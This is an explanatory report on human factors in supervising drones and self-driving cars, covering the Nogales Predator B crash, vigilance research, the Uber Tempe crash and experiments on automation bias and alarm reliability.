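
The NTSB named the operator's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable causes. The contributing factors it listed were the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's inadequate oversight. The Board did not name the lever's double function or the uninformative alarm as a cause or contributing factor, even though its first two recommendations to CBP were about them.

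Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disagreed with this emphasis and thought the operators' errors were probably byproducts of faulty design and poor management. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, they sorted the same events with HFACS, the four-level classification that the Army and Air Force teams had used. They listed the lever's design, the lockups and the ignition's dependence on the satellite system among the preconditions for the crew's unsafe acts, and attributed all three to General Atomics. At the organizational level, they listed complacency about maintenance and training, the lack of a simulator, and an unclear division of responsibility between the official who approved operators for the Defense Department and his counterpart at CBP.

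Carrigan and colleagues' criticism applies more to the NTSB's statement of probable cause than to the investigation as a whole. Only two of the 17 recommendations to CBP concern training operators. Most of the others concern equipment, maintenance, procedures and management. Carrigan and colleagues also treat the need for systematic reliability analysis as missing from the NTSB report, but the NTSB's letter criticized CBP for not requiring General Atomics to do a comprehensive safety assessment and asked the agency to adopt a systematic process for finding hazards.

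The MIT group's paper relies on the NTSB for its facts and offers another interpretation of the same evidence. Some of its classifications are doubtful. It counts the Border Patrol agent's departure from the station as an unsafe act, but the flight manual called for the technician to replace him at the right console, so the agent was right to give up his seat. The failure was that the technician did not take it. The paper also infers a "culture of complacency" in General Atomics's training from one operator's case, which is weak evidence about a whole program.

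Both accounts treat the instructor's absence as important. He recognized the wrong lever position almost as soon as he saw the console, which is some evidence that they are right. Carrigan and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that he would have prevented the error or caught it in time. But he would have had only a couple of minutes, with the same blank display and ambiguous tone.

The wording matters most for statistics. In a database that records only the probable cause, the Nogales crash would appear under human error, and an engineer searching for console design problems would not find it.

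### How each remedy breaks the chain

Fixing the lockups would have removed the reason to switch consoles, but that proved difficult. In November 2006, another CBP Predator B had a console lockup on an experimental flight, and the operator commanded it to return. During the landing, a fault changed the camera view, and he steered the aircraft off the side of the runway. The aircraft suffered minor damage.

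If crews still have to switch consoles, they can match the controls first. The checklist already required this, and following it would have prevented the crash. But the checklist relies on someone picking it up in an emergency, and the operator at Nogales seems to have remembered the first two items and missed the third. Carrigan and colleagues recommend electronic checklists, which have helped to prevent such lapses in commercial aviation.

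An interlock blocks an action until certain conditions hold, as a microwave oven will not start with its door open, so it does not rely on anyone's memory. Here it would compare the two sets of levers and block the transfer until their positions matched. After the crash, someone proposed a design change of this kind, but by October 2007 the NTSB still could not assess it because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details. The MIT group wanted both a lockout and a warning that would tell the operator why the transfer had failed.

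An interlock can block a transfer that the crew urgently needs. Crews usually switch because one console has failed, and that console may no longer report its lever positions correctly. The interlock could instead compare the new console's levers with the last commands the aircraft accepted. The display should also identify any mismatched lever, so that the crew can correct it in a second or two.

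Giving the engine its own stop control would address the mode error directly. If a guarded switch controlled only the fuel valve, a camera operator would have no reason to leave it at cutoff. Somebody could still do so by accident, for example during maintenance, so it would remain useful to compare the control positions on the two consoles before transfer. The drawback is that each console would have an extra control that does nothing while the console runs the camera.

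Better alerts could have helped later, once the engine had stopped. The NTSB asked for clear visual and audible warnings of engine failures and lockups, ordered by urgency. If the console controlling the aircraft had displayed engine data and a distinct sound had signaled engine failure, the operator might have used his two minutes to restart the engine. Instead, he and the technician thought they had a communication problem and cut the link they could have used to restart it.

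The last chance to save the aircraft was to restart its engine without the ground station's radio, a capability the NTSB also recommended. Even with its satellite equipment powered, the aircraft would have needed either a satellite command to reopen the fuel valve or a program that could reopen it automatically, because the last command to the valve was to close. Such a program would also have to recognize when a crew had stopped the engine on purpose, perhaps because of a fire.

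Training and staffing could help at several of these points. The NTSB asked CBP to ensure that its operators were proficient in emergency procedures and that a backup pilot, or someone equally useful, was readily available. Both requests are sensible, but CBP already had a rule that an instructor must be present, and nobody enforced it. People can ignore a staffing rule just as they can ignore a checklist. The interlock is the stronger remedy for this error because it would have worked even for an undertrained operator who was alone and in a hurry.

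### What a handover gains and loses

The operator went through two handovers that night. At 3 a.m. he took over from a colleague, and about half an hour later he moved from one console to the other. Two months before the crash, *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control* (Tvaryanas, 2006) had reviewed both kinds of handover for the Air Force. It found no human-factors studies of drone handovers, so it drew on other fields, especially air traffic control.

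A change of crew brings in someone less tired. In studies of shift workers, people on 12-hour shifts were more fatigued and performed worse than those on 8- or 10-hour shifts, and Tvaryanas suggested that control should ideally change hands after 6 to 10 hours. He also proposed handing malfunctioning drones to specialist teams that would rehearse rare emergencies and work from a better-equipped station. Such a team could probably have diagnosed a stopped engine faster than the crew at Sierra Vista, but it would have to take over in the middle of an emergency, when a handover is hardest.

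The main drawback of a handover is that the new operator starts without a current picture of the flight. Tvaryanas cites a 1959 study by Kidd and Kinkade in which air traffic controllers performed markedly worse during their first five minutes after taking over. The drop in performance was about half as large when the incoming controllers worked in parallel with the outgoing ones, or watched and listened beforehand. In another study, controllers' errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes on duty, and nearly half came within the first 30. Some of that pattern would appear even if handovers had no effect, because sessions vary in length and controllers therefore spend more total time in the early minutes of a session than in the later ones.

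The 3 a.m. handover probably had little to do with the crash. The operator described the briefing as normal, and he had been flying for 33 minutes when he switched consoles. Fatigue is a more plausible influence, since he was eight and a half hours into a ten-hour night shift, but the NTSB did not list it as a cause or factor.

An operator who switches consoles keeps his knowledge of the flight, but the old console's settings do not move with him. A better briefing would not have moved the lever. Tvaryanas had noted that improper configuration of the station receiving control had already caused accidents. An interlock or a comparison of settings therefore helps when the console changes, whereas an overlap between operators helps when a new person takes over.

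### Drone boats in 2025

Two accidents in US Navy tests in 2025 show that transfers and interfaces between systems still cause trouble, although much less is known about them than about the Nogales crash. In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reported the collision that August, based on videos and people familiar with the program. The boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea.

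A few weeks earlier, a support boat had been towing another BlackSea vessel when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers reached him, and he declined medical attention.

One anonymous source with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomous software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon later paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied the autonomous software, but gave no public reason, so the pause does not establish that the company's software was at fault.

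If the source is correct, the boat accidents partly resembled the Nogales crash, in which the right-hand console was working, the lever did what its designers intended, and the failure arose when control passed from one console to the other. But the Reuters account does not describe what any operator did or which mode the towed boat was in, so readers cannot tell from it whether either boat accident involved a mode error. Investigators could identify a mode error at Nogales because the ground station had recorded the lever's position one second after the transfer.

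## Watching for rare events: drone experiments and the Tempe car crash

The operator at Nogales made his error in a hurry, with a frozen screen, but operators of highly automated vehicles spend far more of their time with little to do. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that Predator operators worked shifts of up to 12 hours. A former squadron commander said that a mission could mean watching one suspected hiding place for weeks or months.

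People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have argued about its cause since the 1940s. The cause affects how an employer should respond, because a rest helps a tired operator but may do little for a bored one.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes on their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reduced their job to a simple test, which he published in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and the participant, sitting alone, had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. The watch lasted two hours, and each half hour contained 12 double jumps at irregular intervals among roughly 1,800 movements.

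Participants missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the last, although the jumps were as easy to see at the end as at the beginning. Most of the decline in detection came early. When Mackworth let people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline largely disappeared. Telephoning participants in the middle of the watch to ask them to do even better also improved detection for a while.

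More misses do not always mean that people see less well. Participants may instead have become more reluctant to press the key, having learned that double jumps are rare. This is the same trade-off as with the roll sensors, where a higher alarm threshold produced more misses and fewer false alarms. Researchers separate the two effects with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

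Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a participant detects 84 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and presses the key wrongly 9 times. Later he detects 74 percent and presses wrongly 3 times. (The false alarm counts are invented.) His d′ is about 3.6 in both periods, so he can tell the jumps apart as well as before but has become more cautious. If he had pressed wrongly 9 times in the later period too, his d′ would have fallen to 3.2, a loss of sensitivity. Rest might restore sensitivity, but a participant who has become more cautious needs a different remedy, such as practice signals that make real ones less surprising.

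### Depleted attention or boredom

One explanation of the decline, which the psychologist Joel Warm did much to develop, is that sustained attention is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than it recovers. If so, demanding tasks should produce the steepest declines, participants should report high workload and stress, and only a rest or a change of task should restore performance.

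The other explanation is that watching offers too little to do. People's minds wander, and they put in less effort because effort seems to make no difference. If so, performance should suffer most when events are few, people should look for something else to do, and giving them a reason to try harder should restore performance at once, without rest.

Mackworth's results fit both explanations. The rest periods could have restored a depleted resource or relieved boredom. The effect of the telephone call is harder to explain by depletion, because the call gave participants hardly any rest. However, a tired person can sometimes make up for fatigue with extra effort.

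His test also differs greatly from supervising drones. Participants watched a single clock they could not control, while a drone operator has several displays and can always change a plan or move a camera. Simulations of drone control show whether the decline still occurs under those conditions.

### Four hours with four simulated vehicles

Mary "Missy" Cummings and her laboratory at MIT tested operators over a watch closer to the length of a real one. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, and *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes the experiment in more detail. Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures left usable data for only 30, aged 19 to 32.

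Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. They marked areas to search, labeled the targets the vehicles found, and approved strikes on hostile ones. Planning software also prompted them to review a new schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Very little else happened, because a vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map and there were only four targets, one of which became detectable at the start of each hour. Participants sat three to a room with food, phones, books, and a spare screen with internet access.

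Hart scored how many targets each person found and destroyed, and how quickly. Hart also measured attention from video recordings. People counted as "directed" when they were only watching or using the simulation, "divided" when they watched it while doing something else, such as eating, and "distracted" when they were not watching it.

On average they were directed 34 percent of the time, divided 22 percent and distracted 44 percent. Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then leveled off. Hart treats this as a vigilance decrement, but Mackworth counted missed signals, while the video shows only where people were looking. Someone who has learned that nothing much happens in an hour may sensibly look less often.

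Participants also created searches and revised schedules when nobody had asked them to, as the boredom explanation would predict. The required tasks took less than 2 percent of their time, but they spent 11 percent of it using the software, with no significant difference between the three groups. People who did more of this unrequested work found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets already found, probably because each intervention interrupted the automatic tracking.

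The change in reaction times is less clear. Mastracchio and colleagues report that reaction times to the software's prompts "generally decreased" over the four hours. Read literally, this means that people responded faster while paying less attention, which practice could explain. But the same sentence goes on to describe the fall in directed attention, so "decreased" may loosely mean that reactions got worse. Hart instead reports that people with more required work reacted more slowly. Neither report is good evidence that operators slow down over a long watch.

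The study's top performer, a 19-year-old student, was directed for 75 percent of the time and distracted for 12 percent. The man in second place scored almost as well, although by Hart's count he was distracted for 37 percent of the time. He spent two hours of the session in a political argument with another participant, but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Whenever he did, his opponent turned to a project on her own laptop, and she was not among the top performers.

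Published accounts disagree about how often he was distracted. Mastracchio and colleagues say "almost one-third" of the time, while Mkrtchyan and colleagues say he was distracted 45 percent of the time and directed 37 percent. Hart gives the same two percentages in reverse, so somebody probably swapped them. By any of these figures, he looked away far more than the winner did.

He was not unusual, since six of Hart's eight top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, two of them for about 70 percent. The eight averaged 41 percent, only slightly below the average for all participants.

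MIT News reported that operators performed better with a little distraction, but the experiment could not establish this because everyone had distractions available, leaving no undistracted group for comparison. People who paid more attention tended to score higher, although the correlation was modest (0.37) and narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual threshold. With only four targets to find, luck must also have affected who scored highest. The study does show that a person can look away often and still do well, provided that the vehicles are slow and he looks back soon enough.

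### Shorter watches with more to do

A simulation at the University of Central Florida gave operators more to do and an aid that was often wrong. In it, 131 students supervised four drones for two hours, with about two small tasks a minute. In one task, they counted green diamonds among other shapes on a map. In a harder one, they checked whether software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a picture, then authorized or refused a strike. The enemy tanks differed only slightly from friendly ones. The software recommended an answer in both tasks, which the student had to confirm or change. Its recommendations were right 87 percent of the time for about half the students and 60 percent of the time for the others.

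Accuracy on the diamonds was unsteady in the first hour and mostly recovered in the second. Accuracy on the tanks fell in the second hour, and it fell further and for longer among participants with the less reliable aid. Their accuracy was steady for about 45 minutes, declined for the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes.

Depletion explains why performance on the harder task fell most when the aid gave the least help, but it does not easily explain the recovery, since nobody had rested. Participants could see on the map that the drones were nearing the ends of their routes, and they probably made a last effort. Their ratings also suggest boredom more than strain. They felt much less engaged after the two hours but no more distressed, and rated their workload in the 30s out of 100. Some of the variation between blocks may have come from the pictures, because each 15-minute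 block had only seven to nine of each kind.

On the tank task, participants accepted the aid's recommendations less often as time passed, especially when it was unreliable, although the experimenters had expected tired participants to rely on it more. Tired participants may have stopped checking the aid because it was extra work. The measure may also explain part of the decline, because it counts any agreement with the aid as dependence. When an aid is usually right, a person who starts making more mistakes of his own will disagree with it more often, whatever he thinks of it.

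The US Army tested soldiers instead of students, although they were not drone operators either. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), 22 soldiers watched a map in a drone simulator and responded to changed symbols and threats. They did this for two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19 events a minute, with a 15-minute break in between.

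At the slower pace, accuracy was about 92 percent in the first 15 minutes, 88 percent in the next 15 and roughly 80 percent for the rest of the two hours. At the faster pace, it averaged 91 percent and did not fall significantly on the first day. These results give some support for boredom over depletion, but not strong support. A direct comparison of the two paces showed no significant effect, perhaps because the sample was small, and on the second day accuracy also declined at the faster pace. Response times can't help decide between the two explanations, because Kelley and colleagues describe responses as slower at the slow pace but give averages that show the reverse.

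The soldiers also had to avoid caffeine for at least 16 hours beforehand, which few real operators on a long shift would do. Even the "slow" rate was one event every 15 seconds, while the MIT participants might wait half an hour for a prompt. The half-hour figure that recurs in this research is therefore a reason to worry about long watches, but it has not been measured as a limit for drone crews.

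Both explanations are probably partly right. People seem to tire when signals are hard to tell apart, and they stop trying when nothing happens for a long time. An operator supervising a vehicle can face both problems, waiting a long time and then having to make a difficult judgment.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself under the supervision of an operator in the driver's seat. The operator had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a direct view of the road, so latency and a poor camera picture played no part. But like the participants in the drone experiments, she had to watch a machine that usually needed no help.

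The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the car's driving system did as it approached Herzberg at about 44 mph:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar (a laser sensor) detects her as an unidentified, stationary object |
| 4.2 | Classification changes to vehicle |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and other object |
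| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classification changes to unknown, partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classification changes back to bicycle, now fully in the path; the system recognizes an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A gradual slowdown begins, and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

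The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked less than a second later.

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time for the car to stop. At 44 mph, a car travels about 360 feet in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking can stop it in about 90 feet. The software failed to predict where she would go. It used an object's past movement to predict its path, but it discarded that history whenever it reclassified the object. It also assumed that an unidentified object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would probably follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

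Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they were worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for nothing. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would slow gradually and alert the operator. At Tempe, the alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

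A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the delay's effect. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 73 feet from the pedestrian and moving at about 43 mph. Immediate hard braking could not have stopped it in time, but would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, or about 25 mph if the brakes took a quarter of a second to take effect. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive at either speed than at the actual 39 mph.

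The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever the car drove itself, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, against company rules. She was looking down toward the center console until about one second before the impact, and had looked that way for about a third of the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This seems right. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard has to notice the danger about three seconds ahead.

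The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention on automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is closely related, since an operator who hears no alert may take that as a sign that all is well. The vigilance decrement, in its narrow sense, poorly explains her inattention, because the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes and she had chosen to watch something else, rather than watching the road and failing to notice a hazard.

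Her share of time looking away was close to that of the man who came second at MIT, but he could safely look away for longer at a time. Suppose two people each look away for a third of the time, one for 1 second in every 3 and the other for 20 seconds in every minute. If a hazard is visible for only 3 seconds, the first will always have a chance to see it, while the second will miss it altogether 28 percent of the time. If it stays visible for five minutes, both will have a chance to see it. Turning back to the screen every minute and a half was enough for vehicles that took almost an hour to cross a map, but it would be far too seldom in a car at 44 mph.

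The operator's inattention only partly explains the death, because the two safeguards depended on each other and so failed together. Uber let the driving system delay braking because an operator was there to intervene, but the operator had stopped watching a car that nearly always drove itself without trouble. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It cited as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency; Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing; and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

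### Shorter watches and breaks

Shorter watches are the remedy with the longest record of supporting evidence, going back to Mackworth's tests of half-hour rests. The Army's results also suggest that a watch of half an hour or less would end before most of the decline in performance. Kelley and colleagues proposed switching operators between tasks at set intervals but did not test the idea.

Every change of operator on a drone also has a drawback. Half-hour watches would require 15 handovers in an eight-hour shift. If performance is worse for the first five minutes after each one, as it was among the air traffic controllers whom Tvaryanas cites, operators would perform below their best for about 75 minutes of the shift. It therefore makes more sense to rotate the people who only watch the camera picture more often than the person flying the aircraft.

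Breaks would probably not have saved Herzberg. The operator had lost interest in the road well before any sensible schedule would have relieved her.

### A second operator

Uber had two people in each test car until the fall of 2017, when it removed the one in the passenger seat. The remaining operator took over tagging events on a tablet in addition to watching the road. This gave her a legitimate reason to look toward the center of the car, and nobody sat beside her to notice when she was looking at a phone instead.

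If two people each miss 20 percent of hazards independently, only 4 percent of hazards will be missed by both. But people in the same car are bored by the same empty road, and each may assume that the other is watching, so together they miss between 4 and 20 percent. Two operators can also distract each other, as happened during the political argument at MIT. At Nogales the technician was in the room but busy with something else. A second operator is likely to help most when given a separate job, such as calling out hazards or checking that the first operator is watching, and no competing duties.

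None of the experiments described here measured how much a second operator helps. Uber restored the second operator after the crash but made several other changes, so one could not tell from its later record how much the second operator contributed.

### Monitoring the operator's gaze

Uber's car already had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. A system that sounds an alarm after two seconds of looking away could have interrupted her that night, which a recording could not do. Uber added real-time monitoring before it resumed testing on public roads.

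Gaze monitoring suits this kind of inattention because an operator watching a phone is easy to detect. It works less well for someone who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. The MIT researchers' video coding had the same limitation, which may be one reason directed attention predicted performance only modestly. The time an operator may look away also has to depend on the vehicle. A two-second limit is reasonable in a moving car, but at a desk with four slow drones it would set off the alarm constantly, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

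### Secondary tasks and reminders

The man who came second at MIT seems to have stayed alert between checks by arguing about politics, which suggests that a secondary task might help. Kelley and colleagues tested this idea on the second day of their experiment. Some soldiers also kept a drone's camera pointed at a target, others had five minutes of bright light before each two-hour session, and a third group had neither. Neither remedy showed a clear benefit, but two of the three groups had only five people each, too few to rule out a useful effect.

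A secondary task is safest when it keeps the operator's eyes on the vehicle and the operator can stop doing it instantly. Manually tracking a target meets the first condition, but watching a television show on a phone meets neither very well, because the operator has to look away from the vehicle and has a reason to keep watching the show.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to teach other people to check the simulation often, as the second-placed man had. They played chimes through headphones at varying rates to prompt participants to return to the simulation. Nine MIT students each completed two four-hour sessions, one with the chimes and one without. The chimes had no significant effect on attention or performance, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants were already paying attention and could not understand why they were being told to do so.

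These students had little need for the chimes, because they were distracted only 12 percent of the time, against 44 percent in the earlier study. The most distracted student did tend to look back when the chimes were frequent. His score was lower in the session with chimes than in the one without, but it was above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. Mkrtchyan and colleagues therefore suggest that the method may help people like him. However, he beat the average only because the others' scores fell further, and since the chimes came in his first session, practice may explain the difference. The method has not been tested on the people most likely to need it.

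Employers could also try to hire people who stay attentive. MIT News reports that conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the first MIT experiment, but no personality trait predicted performance among the 131 students in Florida. Cummings also worried that a very conscientious operator might hesitate to fire a weapon.

### Summoning the operator

The other approach is to stop requiring the operator to watch constantly. The vehicle handles ordinary events itself and calls the operator when it needs help, as robotaxis do when they stop and contact a remote assistant for advice. The operator can then read a book between calls without putting anyone at risk.

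This only works if the vehicle detects early enough that it needs help. Uber's system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when even an alert operator could have done little. A better design might have treated the repeated changes of classification as a warning. Within three seconds, the software classified the same object as a vehicle, then as something else, then as a bicycle, which suggested that its classifications were unreliable. Slowing down would have gained time. But sensors misclassify harmless objects too, so the car would also have slowed for many shadows and parked bicycles. Uber's engineers had faced the same choice between misses and false alarms when they added the one-second delay.

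The vehicle also has to keep itself safe while the operator works out what is happening. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. A drone has to keep flying, so someone in the crew still needs to know the state of the aircraft when the alarm sounds.

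## Relying on imperfect automated aids: the drone-control experiments

An operator who relies on an alarm to detect faults is vulnerable to the alarm's own errors. If the alarm stays silent during a real fault, he may miss the fault too, which psychologists call an omission error. If it sounds when nothing is wrong, or recommends the wrong action, he may make a commission error by obeying it without checking, or even when other instruments contradict it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid or rely on its silence despite other available evidence, leads to both kinds of error.

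No threshold removes both misses and false alarms, as the roll-sensor example showed, so a designer has to choose which error the operator will face more often. That choice also affects how the operator behaves when the aid is right.

### Following the computer

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but told them that the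 map and gauges were always right.

The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka reports in *Automation*, written for NASA, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). Although the correct information was on the same screen, students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65 percent), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

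The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid got about 11 more right than students without it, and on the remaining 12 they got about 6 fewer right. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving the score once it failed on roughly one event in five. This assumes people would have followed a worse aid just as often, which they probably would not.

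The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds. Skitka compared this to social loafing, in which people put in less effort when they share a task with others.

Professional pilots made errors similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little reason to care about an imaginary engine. Aviation Today describes simulated airline flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire to check. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, then stated in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots were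 likely to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An investigator who later asks a crew whether they checked for other signs may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

Evidence from newer AI aids is more mixed. In the experiments covered by *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which tested software that explains its output, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, also describe research on modern AI workplaces as limited. The size of the effect in students and crowd workers is therefore a poor estimate for trained drone crews, although the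 engine-fire trial shows that expertise does not always prevent it.

### Automation bias and complacency

The NTSB blamed the Tempe operator's inattention on complacency, which researchers had usually studied separately from automation bias. Researchers typically find complacency when people monitor a machine while doing something else by hand. Automation bias occurs when people make decisions with an aid that gives advice or fails to give it.

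Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. Suppose an engine overheats while an operator is busy with a camera, and the alarm fails. He has not looked at the temperature gauge for ten minutes because the alarm has always worked, so he misses the fault. In this one failure, not checking the gauge is complacency, and missing the fault is an omission error, a form of automation bias.

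Commission errors overlap less clearly with complacency. An operator who shuts down a healthy engine may never have looked at the gauges, which could be complacency. But he may also have read them and trusted the computer instead, or looked at a normal reading without taking it in. Moving the gauge next to the alarm message would help an operator who had not looked, but probably not one who trusted the message over the gauge.

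Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not cure it. It is harder to say how much checking would be enough. An operator who ignores a gauge for ten minutes to deal with a more urgent problem may be using his time well, and his choice may look careless only because of how things turned out. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that even the term "over-reliance" can mislead investigators about causes, so that they choose training or new procedures that do not address the problem. Trust also does not always grow over a watch. Wohleber and colleagues (2019) found that the Florida students they tested agreed with their aid less as time passed.

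### Reliance and compliance

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm: reliance while it is silent and compliance when it sounds. An operator who relies on it fully doesn't check the gauges and gives all his attention to other work. An operator who complies fully drops his other work and deals with the alarm at once.

In principle, misses should reduce only the operator's trust in the system's silence, and false alarms only his trust in its alarms. When the system misses faults, he has to keep checking the gauges, which leaves less time for everything else, but he should still respond quickly to alarms if they are rarely false. False alarms make him respond late or not at all, but he can still trust the system's silence if it never misses a fault.

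In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens used two experiments with a simulated drone to test how an alarm's misses and false alarms affect reliance and compliance. Participants flew the drone along a series of legs, searched for targets and monitored four gauges for system failures, with an alarm to alert them to failures. More misses affected only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance. The measures were too insensitive to settle the point.

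Wickens, Dixon and colleagues then repeated part of the work while tracking participants' eyes, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). After a practice leg, 39 student pilots flew nine legs each. At the end of each leg they circled a target, zoomed in with a camera and answered a question about it, such as which weapons stood on one side of a building. They also looked for small camouflaged targets along the route. Ten times, a gauge went out of range for 30 seconds.

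One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and a fourth had an alarm that missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect. "Busy" here means that the pilot was inspecting a target when a failure occurred.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
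|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of gaze on gauges when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Small targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

When pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure, and all three alarms made responses faster. But when pilots were busy with something else, those with either imperfect alarm detected far fewer failures than those with no alarm.

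The eye movements fit Meyer's distinction fairly well. Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked at the gauges within about 4 seconds when it sounded, as quickly as those with a perfect alarm. Their compliance was intact, but they directed three times as much of their gaze at the gauges while the alarm was silent, and they seem to have found fewer targets as a result. Pilots with frequent false alarms took 16 seconds to look, then apparently spent several more seconds checking that the failure was real before responding.

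The false alarms also seem to have made pilots rely less on the alarm when it was silent. These pilots looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with a perfect alarm, even though silence nearly always meant that nothing was wrong. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms cause a general distrust of the system.

The experiment was small, with about ten pilots in each group, and the differences in targets found were not statistically significant. The timings are also rough, because pilots without an alarm had a later average time for looking at the gauges than for responding, so the two averages must cover different events. Since the pilots knew what errors to expect, the results do not show how many false alarms it takes to slow down an operator who was not told what to expect.

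### False alarms and misses compared

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes a simpler test with many more errors. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring one gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to remember a target value and a permitted range, and work out whether the needle had left that range. Each student completed 80 experimental trials, half of which included a failure. One group had an alarm with 32 false alarms and no misses, and another had an alarm with 32 misses and no false alarms. A third group had a perfect alarm, and a fourth had no alarm.

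False alarms impaired detection more than misses did. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.0 for students with the false-alarm-prone system, 2.6 for those with the miss-prone one, and 3.0 for those with no alarm. Both unreliable alarms also worsened tracking before any alarm sounded or failure occurred, which suggests that students were checking the gauge instead of relying on the alarm's silence.

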